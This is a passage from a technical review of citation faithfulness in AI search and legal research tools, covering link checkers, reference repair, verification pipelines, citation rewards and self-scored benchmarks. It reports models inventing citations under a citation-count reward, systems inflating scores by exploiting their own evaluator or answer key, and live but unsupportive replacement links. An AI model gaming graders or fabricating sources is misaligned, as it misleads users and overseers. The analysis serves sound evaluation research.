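Exact quotation does not explain most of this gain. In another version, a single model wrote both the references and the claims, and it also had to quote exactly. All its quotations matched the sources, but they supported only 68 to 70 percent of its sentences. Support reached 90 percent when a separate model wrote the claims without seeing the passages. That model could still add facts from memory, but it had much less text beyond the references to draw on.

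Xia and colleagues report that ReClaim lost an average of 6.0 percent of content compared with ChatGPT across the three question sets, but the results varied widely. ReClaim gained content on ASQA and lost nearly a third on ExpertQA. A stricter variant that only summarized each reference raised support to between 94 and 98 percent, but its content score on ASQA fell to 33.0 percent. The support scores may also be somewhat too high, because the entailment model that produced them had helped to filter the training data.

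ReClaim's output is more than twice as long as the answer alone, because the model writes out every quotation. Anthropic's interface avoids most of this extra generation because the model gives a location and the software fills in the text. Readers have less to check, since the quoted sentences are about a fifth as long as the passages cited by the usual method. The format works poorly for conclusions that combine several sources, and it requires a reference even for sentences that need none.

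### Giving the model a link checker

Rao and colleagues gave three models their link checker, urlhealth, and asked them to answer 435 ExpertQA questions. When a link returns a 404 error, the tool labels it "dead" if an archived copy exists and "likely hallucinated" if none does. It leaves all other errors unclassified. The models could call the tool repeatedly and replace links that failed.

| | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
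|---|---|---|---|
| Non-resolving before correction (%) | 16.0 | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Non-resolving in final answers (%) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Dead, as a share of links proposed (%) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Likely hallucinated, same basis (%) | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Unclassified, same basis (%) | 19.7 | 10.3 | 20.2 |
| Average rounds of correction | 2.5 | 1.6 | 4.1 |

GPT-5.1's figures appear to conflict. Its non-resolving rate should equal the sum of its dead and likely hallucinated links, which is 2.4 percent, but the reported rate is 0.6 percent. The different denominators may explain this. The 0.6 percent is a share of the links in final answers, while the 2.4 percent is a share of all the links the model proposed, which may include some it later replaced. Gemini's figures fit this explanation, at 0.7 percent of proposed links and 0.1 percent of final ones.

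Claude's figures fit less well, because the rate of bad links is higher in its final answers (0.8 percent) than among its proposed links (0.5 percent). That could happen only if Claude dropped about a third of its links and kept nearly all the bad ones. The paper does not reconcile the two sets of figures. Read cautiously, they show that GPT-5.1's rate fell from 16.0 percent to between 0.6 and 2.4 percent, which is still a large improvement.

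The unclassified links matter more for the final rates. In the browser check by Rao and colleagues, 11.0 percent of GPT-5.1's unclassified links, 13.5 percent of Gemini's and 8.5 percent of Claude's were dead. If those shares also hold after correction, the tool missed dead links equal to about 2.2, 1.4 and 1.7 percent of each model's total, respectively. The paper's "under 1%" therefore includes only failures the tool can recognize. The improvement is still real, because the rates before correction omit the same kind of link.

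The tool also depends on the model acting on its results. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano called the checker but kept proposing links the checker had flagged. In its final answers, 7.5 percent of links did not resolve, and 48 hallucinated links remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. A program that deletes flagged links would avoid this problem but leave some claims without a citation.

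The resolution rate does not measure whether a source supports a claim. A model can raise the rate by replacing a dead link with a live page on the same topic that lacks the cited fact, but the reader still can't verify the claim there. If a link is stale, pointing to the archived copy is safer because it keeps the original source.

### Finding the source behind a wrong reference

Proving that a reference is wrong does not reveal which work it was meant to cite. *CITEANCHOR* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) tested detecting faulty references and identifying the intended works as separate tasks. Its benchmark, CiteResolve, contains 423 faulty references from real papers. Annotators could trace 252 of them to a single real work but not the other 171. Of the traceable references, 73 percent had errors only in the author names.

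Two cases show the difference. One reference gives the title of a real paper on molecular data, ATOM3D, but seven of the ten authors it lists did not write the paper. The title still identifies the work. The other reference cites a survey on deploying language models efficiently, but its arXiv identifier leads to an unrelated paper, and no bibliographic database lists the title. Some web pages repeat the reference, but this only shows that others have copied it.

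A working identifier is weak evidence that the cited paper exists. Of the 39 untraceable references with an arXiv identifier, 35 had one that led to a real paper, but none of those papers had the cited title.

CiteAnchor, the method that Tong and colleagues propose, has three steps:

1. **Search.** It looks up any identifiers, then searches bibliographic databases, and uses general web search only if these find no plausible match.
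2. **Compare.** It marks the title, authors, venue, year and identifier as matching, conflicting or undetermined, and decides whether the reference is wrong. Fixed rules settle about 80 percent of references and a language model judges the rest.
3. **Resolve.** If the reference is wrong and exactly one real work fits the evidence, it proposes that work. Otherwise it proposes nothing.

The table shows results with GPT-5.6 Luna as the underlying model. Success means recognizing that the reference is wrong and either naming the right source or correctly proposing none.

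| Method | Traceable references given the right source | Untraceable references correctly left without one | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 21 of 252 | 33 of 171 | 12.8% |
| Model with web search | 194 of 252 | 53 of 171 | 58.4% |
| CiteAnchor | 158 of 252 | 158 of 171 | 74.7% |

Web search found the right source more often, but CiteAnchor leads overall because it is much better at recognizing when a reference can't be traced. On the other 118 untraceable references, the model with web search either accepted the reference as genuine or attached a source that the evidence did not justify. At these success rates, web search would lead overall if more than about 81 percent of the faulty references were traceable, compared with 60 percent in the benchmark. That calculation weights missed and false repairs equally, although false repairs are usually worse.

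For instance, a model might write a claim from memory and invent a reference for it. A repair tool might then replace the reference with a real paper that has a similar title, without telling the reader. The new reference resolves and passes a link check, but the model never read that paper, and the paper may not support the claim. The repair also removes the clearest sign of the problem, which was that the original reference didn't resolve. A safer tool would show the original reference beside the proposed one, mark the change, and check the new source against the claim.

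CiteAnchor is given only the reference, not the claim, so it cannot do that last check. Tong and colleagues say it is not meant for automatic correction without verification.

### Checking and rewriting the answer

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, check support before the reader sees the answer. Their system has three stages:

1. **Draft.** A model answers from five passages, with citations. An entailment model tests each statement against the passages it cites, and the system discards those that fail.
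2. **Collect evidence.** The model considers each passage separately. If the passage looks useful, the model answers the question from it alone. The entailment model filters these statements too, and the system labels the survivors with the passage number.
3. **Rewrite.** The model merges the surviving statements into one answer, removing repetition and combining citations.

The second stage makes citation easier because each statement is already linked to the passage it came from. It also recovers facts that the draft missed. On ASQA, all five models that Qian and colleagues tested included more correct answers than with ordinary one-step prompting. On ELI5, citations improved but every model covered fewer key claims.

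| Model, on ELI5 | Citation *F*<sub>1</sub>, one step | Citation *F*<sub>1</sub>, VeriCite | Key claims, one step (%) | Key claims, VeriCite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 38.3 | 59.1 | 12.8 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.0 | 50.7 | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 31.2 | 39.7 | 14.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.7 | 55.3 | 14.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41.9 | 56.9 | 15.7 | 13.7 |

Coverage fell by 12 to 17 percent of its original level. Working through passages one at a time may also reduce accuracy on questions that require combining them. On MuSiQue, a set of such questions, Llama-3-8B's share of correct answers fell from 12.2 to 8.4 percent, although both Qwen models improved slightly.

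The entailment check produced the gain in citation quality. Without it, Llama-3-8B's citation *F*<sub>1</sub> on ASQA fell from 77.7 to 68.9, slightly below one-step prompting, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Even with the check, citation recall was only 81 percent, probably in part because the final rewrite comes after the last check and can change a statement so that its source no longer supports it. Checking the finished text again would catch some of these cases.

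The method can take 12 model calls per question (a draft, five decisions about usefulness, up to five separate answers and a rewrite), while ordinary prompting takes one. On 200 questions, replacing the entailment model with the far larger DeepSeek-R1 as the judge gave almost the same citation *F*<sub>1</sub> (79.2 against 80.1), and using Llama-3-8B to check its own statements gave 73.0.

### What deletion costs

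Suppose a set of answers contains 100 sentences, each with one fact and one citation. The citations support 70 of the sentences. Another 20 are true but cite the wrong passage, and 10 are false. A judge accepts 80 percent of the supported sentences and 10 percent of the rest, and the system deletes everything the judge rejects.

| Sentences | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True and supported | 70 | 56 |
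| True but wrongly cited | 20 | 2 |
| False | 10 | 1 |
| **Total** | 100 | 59 |
| **Citation precision** | 70% | 95% |
| **True facts in the answers** | 90 | 58 |

Precision rises by 25 points, but the system deletes 32 true facts to remove 9 false ones. Fourteen of the true facts had good citations that the judge wrongly rejected, and the other 18 needed a different source. Searching again for each rejected claim could recover many of these facts, but would take more computation. A system could also narrow a claim to what its source supports, or keep it and mark it as unverified.

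Deletion may still be the right choice where one false statement could do serious harm, such as a wrong dose in a medical answer. But in a literature review, losing a third of the true findings could do more harm than a false statement.

### Rewarding supported citations in training

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to cite better, so that its citations need less correction afterwards. In the planting experiments, rewarding only correct final answers did not make search agents' citations measurably more faithful. The reward has to include the citations too, so designers have to decide which properties of the citations to measure.

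Rewarding a model merely for including citations makes it cite more. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal model this way, and citations per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. The model wrote them from memory. In a sample of 84 answers, a script found 12 case names after training, and all 12 passed a format check. Five were the same name, *Boxx v. Long*, which suggests a memorized pattern. The script had shortened some names, so someone would need to search a case database for each one before calling it invented.

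*DEEPRUBRIC* combines form and support:

citation reward = 0.6 × citation *F*<sub>1</sub> + 0.4 × format score.

If the format score runs from 0 to 1, an answer with perfectly formatted citations and no support gets 0.4. An answer with an *F*<sub>1</sub> of 0.6 and a format score of 0.1 also gets 0.4. During training, a model could therefore gain as much from improving its citation format as from finding evidence.

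Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, make the citation reward depend on a correct answer. Their training questions require an agent to identify several unnamed people, places or things on the way to the answer. A language model splits each question into single facts, and the agent gets credit for a fact if it meets three conditions:

- The response names everyone and everything the fact refers to.
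- The cited pages fully support the fact.
- Other supported facts connect it to the final answer, unless it already mentions that answer.

The total reward is

*R* = 0.7 × *O* + 0.3 × *O* × *S*.

*O* is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. *S* is the agent's share of credited facts, divided by the highest share among its attempts at that question. Suppose the best attempt supports four of five facts. A correct answer that supports four earns 1.0, one that supports two earns 0.85, and one that supports none earns 0.7. A wrong answer earns 0 regardless of its citations, so the agent cannot increase its reward by abandoning a hard question and citing easy facts.

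The judge reads only text that the agent retrieved during its search, so an invented URL adds no evidence. Zhang and colleagues also count at most 20 links per response, because an agent could otherwise raise its score by citing very many pages. Within that limit, irrelevant citations do not lower the score. The judge reads the cited pages together, so a fact earns credit even if the supporting page is attached to a different sentence. The reward therefore encourages the agent to cite enough evidence somewhere in the response, but does little to improve citation precision.

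With the largest reading allowance, the 30-billion-parameter agent trained this way scored an average of six percentage points higher on four search benchmarks than one rewarded only for correct answers. These benchmarks measure whether the final answer is right, so the gain is good evidence that a citation reward need not reduce accuracy, but it does not show how much citation support improved.

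## What goes wrong when designers score their own system?

The people who build a retrieval-augmented system often report its citation scores themselves. Those scores can mislead for four reasons, none of which requires bad faith:

- **Favorable definitions.** The designers count doubtful citations as successes or leave some citations out of the total.
- **Selected questions.** They test on questions that the system handles better than the ones its users ask.
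- **Circularity.** The system and the test share a model, a prompt or an answer key.
- **Repeated tuning.** The designers try many versions on one test and report the best result.

### One set of verdicts, five rates

The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, checked 3,490 of its own 4,935 citations and reported 83 percent as accurate. It rated 1,990 as accurate, 918 as having minor issues, 284 as inaccurate, 234 as unsupported and 64 as not verifiable. The 83 percent includes the citations with minor issues; without them, the rate is 57 percent.

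| Rule | Credit | Citations counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor issues pass, and unverifiable citations are left out | 2,908 | 3,426 | 85% |
| Minor issues pass | 2,908 | 3,490 | 83% |
| Minor issues earn half credit | 2,449 | 3,490 | 70% |
| Minor issues fail | 1,990 | 3,490 | 57% |
| Minor issues and unchecked citations fail | 1,990 | 4,935 | 40% |

The last row is a minimum, because some of the 1,445 unchecked citations are probably accurate. If all of them were accurate, the strict rate for the whole site would be 70 percent. The 57 percent rate is a fair estimate for the site only if the checked citations resemble the rest.

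Whether a "minor issue" should pass depends on what the label covers, since a rounded figure does less harm than a wrong month. The site deserves credit for publishing the full breakdown, because nobody could recalculate the rate without it.

Whether designers count claims or answers can matter as much as which verdicts they use. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight research systems on European data protection law and a national civil code. In the data protection test, a system that combined keyword search with GPT-5 averaged 17.9 claims per answer. Only 1.5 percent of its claims were unsupported or contradicted, but 20.1 percent of its answers contained at least one such claim. A company could truthfully advertise either figure as the system's hallucination rate.

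### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

The best-known dispute over self-reported reliability concerns legal research. LexisNexis advertised that its Lexis+ AI "delivers 100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext wrote that its CoCounsel "does not make up facts", and Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, said it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, collected these claims and found no published evidence for them.

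The companies also meant different things by "hallucination". One Thomson Reuters executive seemed to mean only invented cases, statutes or regulations, while another included any plausible answer that was completely false. LexisNexis's promise was about linked citations, so it covered whether a citation resolves but not whether the source supports the claim.

Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named a real case that a different judge had decided. The citation resolved, so the answer was "hallucination-free" in the narrow sense that the cited case exists. A tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question.

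Companies still advertise narrow measures. NexLaw's *The Honest Guide to Legal AI in 2026* reports a 99.9 percent "citation match rate" for the company's own product, based on an audit against Westlaw and Lexis. If a match means that the cited case appears in those databases, the figure is a resolution rate.

### How the 2024 test worked

Magesh and colleagues defined hallucination more broadly. They classified an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source for a claim the source did not establish. They classified it as accurate if it was correct and had valid sources for its main claims, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or was correct but had no citations.

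The test had 202 questions. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation, 70 were specific to a place or date, 30 were about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Magesh and colleagues registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad.

They graded every answer by hand. Another grader, who had not seen the first grades, regraded 48 of the answers and agreed on 85.4 percent of them, with a kappa of 0.77.

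The last column below is calculated from the others and leaves out incomplete answers.

| Tool | Accurate (%) | Incomplete (%) | Hallucinated (%) | Hallucinated, among complete answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a search tool. Ask Practical Law AI appears to match Lexis+ AI on hallucinations, but only because it gave so few complete answers. It searches articles by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, a much smaller collection than the case law available to the other two.

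A link check would miss many of the errors. For example, Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court case *Robers v. United States* to support the claim that collateral counts as a return of part of a fraudulently obtained loan. The case exists, but the Court held the opposite. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases because a lawyer has to read the opinion to notice them.

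### The vendors' replies

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered only Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI. Thomson Reuters objected that the researchers should have tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research instead. The researchers answered that the company had denied them access, as Lerner reported for Law360 Pulse. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) fairly criticized the study for quoting an executive's claim that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", because the executive was describing the product the researchers had not tested.

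Thomson Reuters then gave them access. The Westlaw tool hallucinated on a third of the questions, about twice as often as the other two.

Thomson Reuters responded that its own tests showed about 90 percent accuracy. The company had used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior lawyer settling disagreements. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024) compared this figure with the study's 42 percent.

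Different definitions of success could explain part of the gap. The 42 percent doesn't count refusals and uncited answers as successes. If it did, the Westlaw tool would score 67 percent. That would still leave a gap of 23 points, so the questions or the grading must also have differed.

Thomson Reuters suggested that the study included types of question its customers rarely ask. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately made the test hard and that it does not estimate the error rate in everyday use. But trick questions do not explain the errors, because accuracy was highest on questions with a false premise. Hallucination rates also stayed high on general legal research, the tools' main purpose.

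Both figures could therefore be right for the questions used to measure them. A lawyer choosing a tool would care more about performance on everyday questions, but outsiders cannot check the 90 percent figure without seeing the questions and the graded answers.

LexisNexis initially said that its own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination than the Stanford study found, and that the researchers had not contacted it, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024). It then used the results in its marketing, promoting Lexis+ AI in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* as accurate more than three times as often as Ask Practical Law AI. The claim is true, but Ask Practical Law AI left most questions without a complete answer. Lexis+ AI was accurate about one and a half times as often as the Westlaw tool tested later.

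The same article restates the company's promise as linked citations free of hallucinations, "not perfection". This is clearer than the original advertising, but a reader still has to know that the promise covers the link and not the legal claim.

### What later tests found

Later tests do not settle how well the leading products work now. In July 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI tested three smaller legal products and ChatGPT on 200 questions from law firms, and it published the results that October. The design described in *VLAIR* (2025) avoids several of the problems above, because the vendors did not see the questions in advance and the lawyers and law librarians who graded the answers did not know which product had produced them.

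The AI products scored between 74 and 78 percent, while a group of lawyers working without generative AI scored 69 percent. Accuracy makes up 50 percent of each score, the quality of the cited sources 40 percent and presentation 10 percent, so the scores are not comparable with the hallucination rates from 2024.

The market leaders were missing from Vals AI's legal research benchmark, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* pointed out. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then withheld its results. The vendor may have had reasons other than a low score, since products change in the months between a test and its publication. But if vendors with disappointing results are more likely to withdraw, the published scores make the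 field look better than it is. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participant is its customer.

Das and colleagues found an unsupported or contradicted claim in 8 to 48 percent of answers, depending on the system and the body of law. They tested research systems, some with much older models. False-premise questions written by hand produced high hallucination rates, whereas the commercial tools were most accurate on such questions in 2024. Designers therefore cannot assume they know which questions will be hard for a particular system.

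In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). One brief isn't enough to estimate how often the product fails. The article also advises caution with the 2024 results because they appear to describe older versions of the products.

### When the system contains its own evaluator

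A test becomes circular when the system can use the evaluator's judgments to improve its own score. The clearest experiment concerns the search step and involves UMBRELA, an open-source tool in which a language model grades how relevant a passage is to a query. Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found that UMBRELA and human assessors ranked the search systems at TREC 2024 in much the same order, and concluded that UMBRELA's judgments could replace fully manual ones for comparing systems.

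Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, asked what would happen if every team built UMBRELA into its system. They re-sorted each system's retrieved passages by UMBRELA's grades, then scored the new rankings twice, once with UMBRELA's grades and once with human grades. The table shows Kendall's *τ*, which measures how closely the two resulting system orders agree.

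| Systems compared | Original rankings | After sorting by UMBRELA's grades |
|---|---|---|
| All 75 | 0.89 | Not reported |
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |

The fair comparison for the overall effect is between 0.84 and 0.63, because the 0.89 figure includes 15 weak systems that any evaluator could easily tell apart from the rest. The share of pairs that UMBRELA and the human assessors ranked in opposite orders rose from 8 to 18 percent.

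Among the top 20 systems, most of the disagreement existed before UMBRELA became part of the systems. The further drop from 0.51 to 0.44 could be chance, since people had judged only 27 queries. Circularity therefore accounts for much of the disagreement across all 60 systems, but less of it among the top 20.

The scores give stronger evidence. When UMBRELA graded the results after the sorting, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality on which 1 is perfect. With human grades, the same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72. If UMBRELA wrongly rates a passage as relevant, the system moves that passage up, and the same error in the evaluation then raises the system's score.

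The new rankings were also better according to the human assessors, so adding UMBRELA was a real improvement. A designer would have good reason to add it, but could then no longer use UMBRELA to measure how much the system had improved.

A system can inflate its score even if its prompt differs from the evaluator's. Clarke's team entered one run in the 2024 track to show how a system could exploit automatic scoring. It collected the top passages from 15 preliminary rankings and had GPT-4o judge them with a prompt from an earlier study. The run came fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under human assessment. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found a similar bias in other data, where model judges favored rankings produced by language models. Whether a judge is lenient toward answers its own model wrote is a separate question.

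### When the reference list comes from the same data

A test can also be circular because of the data it treats as true. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, describes such a case at LEX AI, a company in Kyiv that offers a legal research assistant. The test used 100 questions about Ukrainian law and checked whether each statute cited in the answers appeared in a database built from court decisions. If no court decision in the database had cited a statute, the test counted it as a hallucination.

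Ovcharov scored the same 400 answers from four models with two versions of the database, the second derived ten weeks after the first.

| | Smaller database | Larger database |
|---|---|---|
| Citation records | About 467,000 | 331 million |
| Citations found, by model | 79.1–85.5% | 98.9–99.9% |
| Apparent hallucination rate | 15–21% | 0.1–1.1% |
| Citations flagged | 54 | 4 |

A register of legislation showed that all 54 citations flagged by the smaller database named real statutes. Of the four flagged by the larger one, two were fabricated, one was real, and one could have been a repealed provision. The ranking of the four models also changed, but with 100 questions none of the differences between them was statistically reliable in either test.

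The company's own assistant, LEX Chat, was in the original comparison. It retrieves documents from the same court decisions that supplied the database, so it tends to cite statutes in the database. A rival that cited a real but rarely used statute would lose points for it. The first version of the paper presented LEX Chat's lead as evidence about the value of retrieval. The revised version withdraws that conclusion and excludes LEX Chat from the comparison.

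The designer made this correction and also published the answers and the code. The correction was possible partly because the new database gave such different results. With the old database, repeating the test would have given the same wrong rates.

### Knowing the prompts and the answer key

Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Insider Knowledge*, measured how much a system can gain from knowing its test in advance. They built a report-writing system called Crucible and scored it with AutoARGUE, an automatic evaluator that checks whether a report covers the nuggets in an answer key and whether each citation supports its sentence. The test had 19 report requests, with documents in Chinese, Russian and Farsi. People wrote the nuggets, usually 10 to 20 per request, without help from a language model.

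Crucible normally works in four steps. It invents its own nuggets in the form of questions and answers, retrieves 20 documents, extracts sentences that match the nuggets and assembles a report from them. Dietz and colleagues then gave it two kinds of inside information:

- **The prompts.** Crucible ran AutoARGUE's own checks on each candidate sentence and discarded those that failed.
- **The answer key.** Crucible built its report around the human-written nuggets instead of its own.

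Filtering citations with AutoARGUE's prompt raised Crucible's support score by 18 to 20 percent relative to the basic version. Access to the answer key raised nugget coverage by 44 to 59 percent. With both, Crucible could score between 0.97 and 0.99 on nugget coverage, nuggets per sentence, relevance and citation support.

These scores show an extreme case, because a designer would rarely have the complete answer key. Partial knowledge is more likely, since a model can often guess what an assessor will ask. For a request about lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup, Crucible correctly guessed a nugget about how much a court had ordered the manufacturer, Bayer, to pay Dewayne Johnson. Guessing should be even easier when a language model drafts the answer key, as in some recent benchmarks.

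The near-perfect scores did not correspond to an obviously better report. When the team compared a basic report with one written using both kinds of information, they disagreed about which contained more relevant facts, though one member found the second report's citations more faithful. This is weak evidence either way, because the team judged only one pair of reports and had built the system themselves.

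The team also entered versions of Crucible in three tasks at TREC 2025. In the DRAGUN task, discarding sentences that covered none of Crucible's own nuggets raised support from 0.166 to 0.173, a gain that was not statistically significant. In the RAGTIME task, which used AutoARGUE, filtering citations raised the support score from 0.83 to 0.99. In the RAG task, human assessors judged the citations, and weighted precision was 0.59, 0.69 and 0.80 for different versions.

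This comparison between automatic and human scoring is confounded because the RAGTIME and RAG tasks differed, as did their measures of support. AutoARGUE measures the share of citations that support their sentences, while weighted precision gives half credit for partial support and counts only the first citation in a sentence. The direct test would be to have people judge the same RAGTIME reports before and after filtering, but the paper gives no such result.

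Still, the pattern fits a circular score. AutoARGUE rated all the filtered approaches between 0.97 and 0.99, too narrow a range to separate them, whereas the human assessors saw large differences among the versions they judged. The human scores also suggest a real gain. The paper presents them as a rise from 0.59 to 0.80 and marks the last score as statistically significant, but it does not attribute the rise to a particular change. Filtering out citations that a judge rejects is a sensible way to improve a system, but measuring the result requires a different judge.

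### The best of twenty versions

Even an independent test becomes less informative when designers use it repeatedly. Suppose a team tries *k* versions of a system that are all equally good, with a true support rate *p*. It scores each version on *n* claims and reports the best result. The expected score of the best version is roughly

*p* + *m<sub>k</sub>* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *m<sub>k</sub>* is the average maximum of *k* random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 versions, *m<sub>k</sub>* is 1.87. If the true rate is 70 percent and the test has 100 claims, the best version will score about 0.70 + 1.87 × 0.046, or 78.6 percent.

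| Versions tried | Expected best score, 100 claims | Expected best score, 1,000 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 71.7% |
| 20 | 78.6% | 72.7% |
| 100 | 81.5% | 73.6% |

On new questions, the chosen version would fall back to about 70 percent. The calculation assumes that the versions make unrelated errors, but versions of one system usually fail on many of the same questions, so the inflation is normally smaller than the table shows.

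Tuning can also fit a system too closely to a particular test. A team reads the failures, changes the prompt to fix them and runs the same questions again. Some of the changes will help only with those questions. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports industry experience in which search systems tuned to one ranking measure did worse on signs of user satisfaction, such as clicks and time spent on a page.

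Outside tests can become less reliable with reuse in the same way. Magesh and colleagues had to test the legal tools by typing their questions into the vendors' products, so the vendors could have seen the questions. If a vendor corrects its answers to those questions, the tool will score better on a repeat of the test even if it still makes the same kinds of error on other questions.

### Why designers should still measure their own systems

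Designers can read the system's logs and rerun questions with altered documents, while an outside auditor of a closed product usually sees only the final answer and its links.

Magesh and colleagues note that only vendors know the real mix of legal queries. A vendor's private sample can therefore be more representative than a public benchmark, even though the vendor has an interest in the result. Thomson Reuters' 90 percent could be the more relevant figure for its customers if the sample and grading were sound.

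Privacy sometimes rules out any other approach. In a case study by Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, the design company Canva wanted to test search over users' private files, which its engineers may not read. It used a language model to create artificial files and queries that matched anonymous statistics about real use. Each query had one correct file, known from the start, so nobody had to judge relevance afterwards. The search system contained no language model, which reduced the risk of circularity.

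Canva's artificial test gives the same result each time for the same system. It let engineers reject bad changes before experimenting with the remaining ones on real users. The test only had to predict whether a change would help or hurt, so its absolute scores mattered less.

Microsoft's Bing has used language models to judge relevance since late 2022. Balog and colleagues report that Microsoft chose the prompt that agreed best with feedback from searchers, and that it regularly compares the model's labels with those of trained assessors. These checks can show when the automatic judge begins to drift.

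An inflated score can still help engineers find faults. If a judge is too lenient but equally lenient every day, a drop from 90 to 80 percent after a software update probably means something has broken. The engineers can investigate within hours, whereas an outside audit might take months. The comparison fails if the update changes how the system interacts with the judge, for instance by filtering out citations the judge would reject. If the score rises after such a change, the citations may be better, the system may fit the judge's mistakes more closely, or both.

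## What should a credible report of these scores contain?

Designers can measure their own systems credibly if, before seeing any results, they settle the choices that could favor them, and if they publish enough for readers to recalculate the scores. Such reports have no settled format. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026, described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

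### The procedure

1. **Fix the version.** Before anyone on the team sees the test questions, the designers record the model, the prompts, the search settings and the date of the document index, and stop changing them. Otherwise they could try twenty versions and report the best. The record also lets readers check whether the scores describe the version they are using.
2. **Draw the questions.** Someone outside the team takes a random sample of the questions that users ask. Designers who choose their own questions may favor ones the system handles well. Even seeing the test questions can influence how researchers build a system, as Fröbe, Reimer and colleagues (2023), in *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform*, warn.
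3. **Save the answers and the cited pages on the same day.** Pages change and disappear, and a judge without the source has little to go on. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges who could not see the source document had a balanced accuracy of at most 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. Judges who could see it scored at least 0.775.
4. **Extract the claims by a published rule.** The rule defines a claim, says which claims need a citation, and assigns citations to claims. If the designers wrote it after seeing the verdicts, they could drop awkward sentences as "not claims". The report also needs to give its formulas. Farzi, Hagen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Judge*, use one score for the share of citations that support their sentence and another for the share of cited sentences whose citations all do. If four sentences have two citations each, and one citation fails in each of two sentences,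 the scores are 75 and 50 percent.
5. **Judge the claims blind.** Judges see the claims in random order, mixed with claims from other systems and without system names. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommends hiding names because people may favor a system they hope to deploy. People should also decide before they see a model's verdict, since they tend to accept suggestions. A distinctive citation style can reveal the system, so a script should first put all the answers in one format.
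6. **Report every exclusion.** Suppose judges can read the sources for only 360 of 400 claims, and 324 of those have support. The rate is 90 percent for the readable claims, but for all 400 it could be anywhere from 81 to 91 percent.

### How precise is a support rate?

Suppose judges find support for 360 of 400 claims, or 90 percent. A different sample of questions would give a somewhat different rate. The simple 95 percent margin of error is

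1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1/400) ≈ 0.029,

or 2.9 percentage points either way.

This formula treats the claims as independent. Claims in the same answer usually are not, because they share a question and often a source, and one misread page can spoil several of them. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *m* is the number of claims per answer and *ρ* is the correlation between claims in the same answer. If the 400 claims come from 40 answers of 10 claims each, and *ρ* is 0.2 (an assumed value), the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The margin grows by the square root of 2.8, from 2.9 to 4.9 points. The 400 claims are then worth about 143 independent ones.

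Judging more claims from the same answers therefore helps much less than adding questions. The table keeps the support rate at 90 percent and *ρ* at 0.2.

| Answers | Claims per answer | Claims judged | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 4.6 |
| 80 | 5 | 400 | 3.9 |
| 80 | 10 | 800 | 3.5 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.9 |

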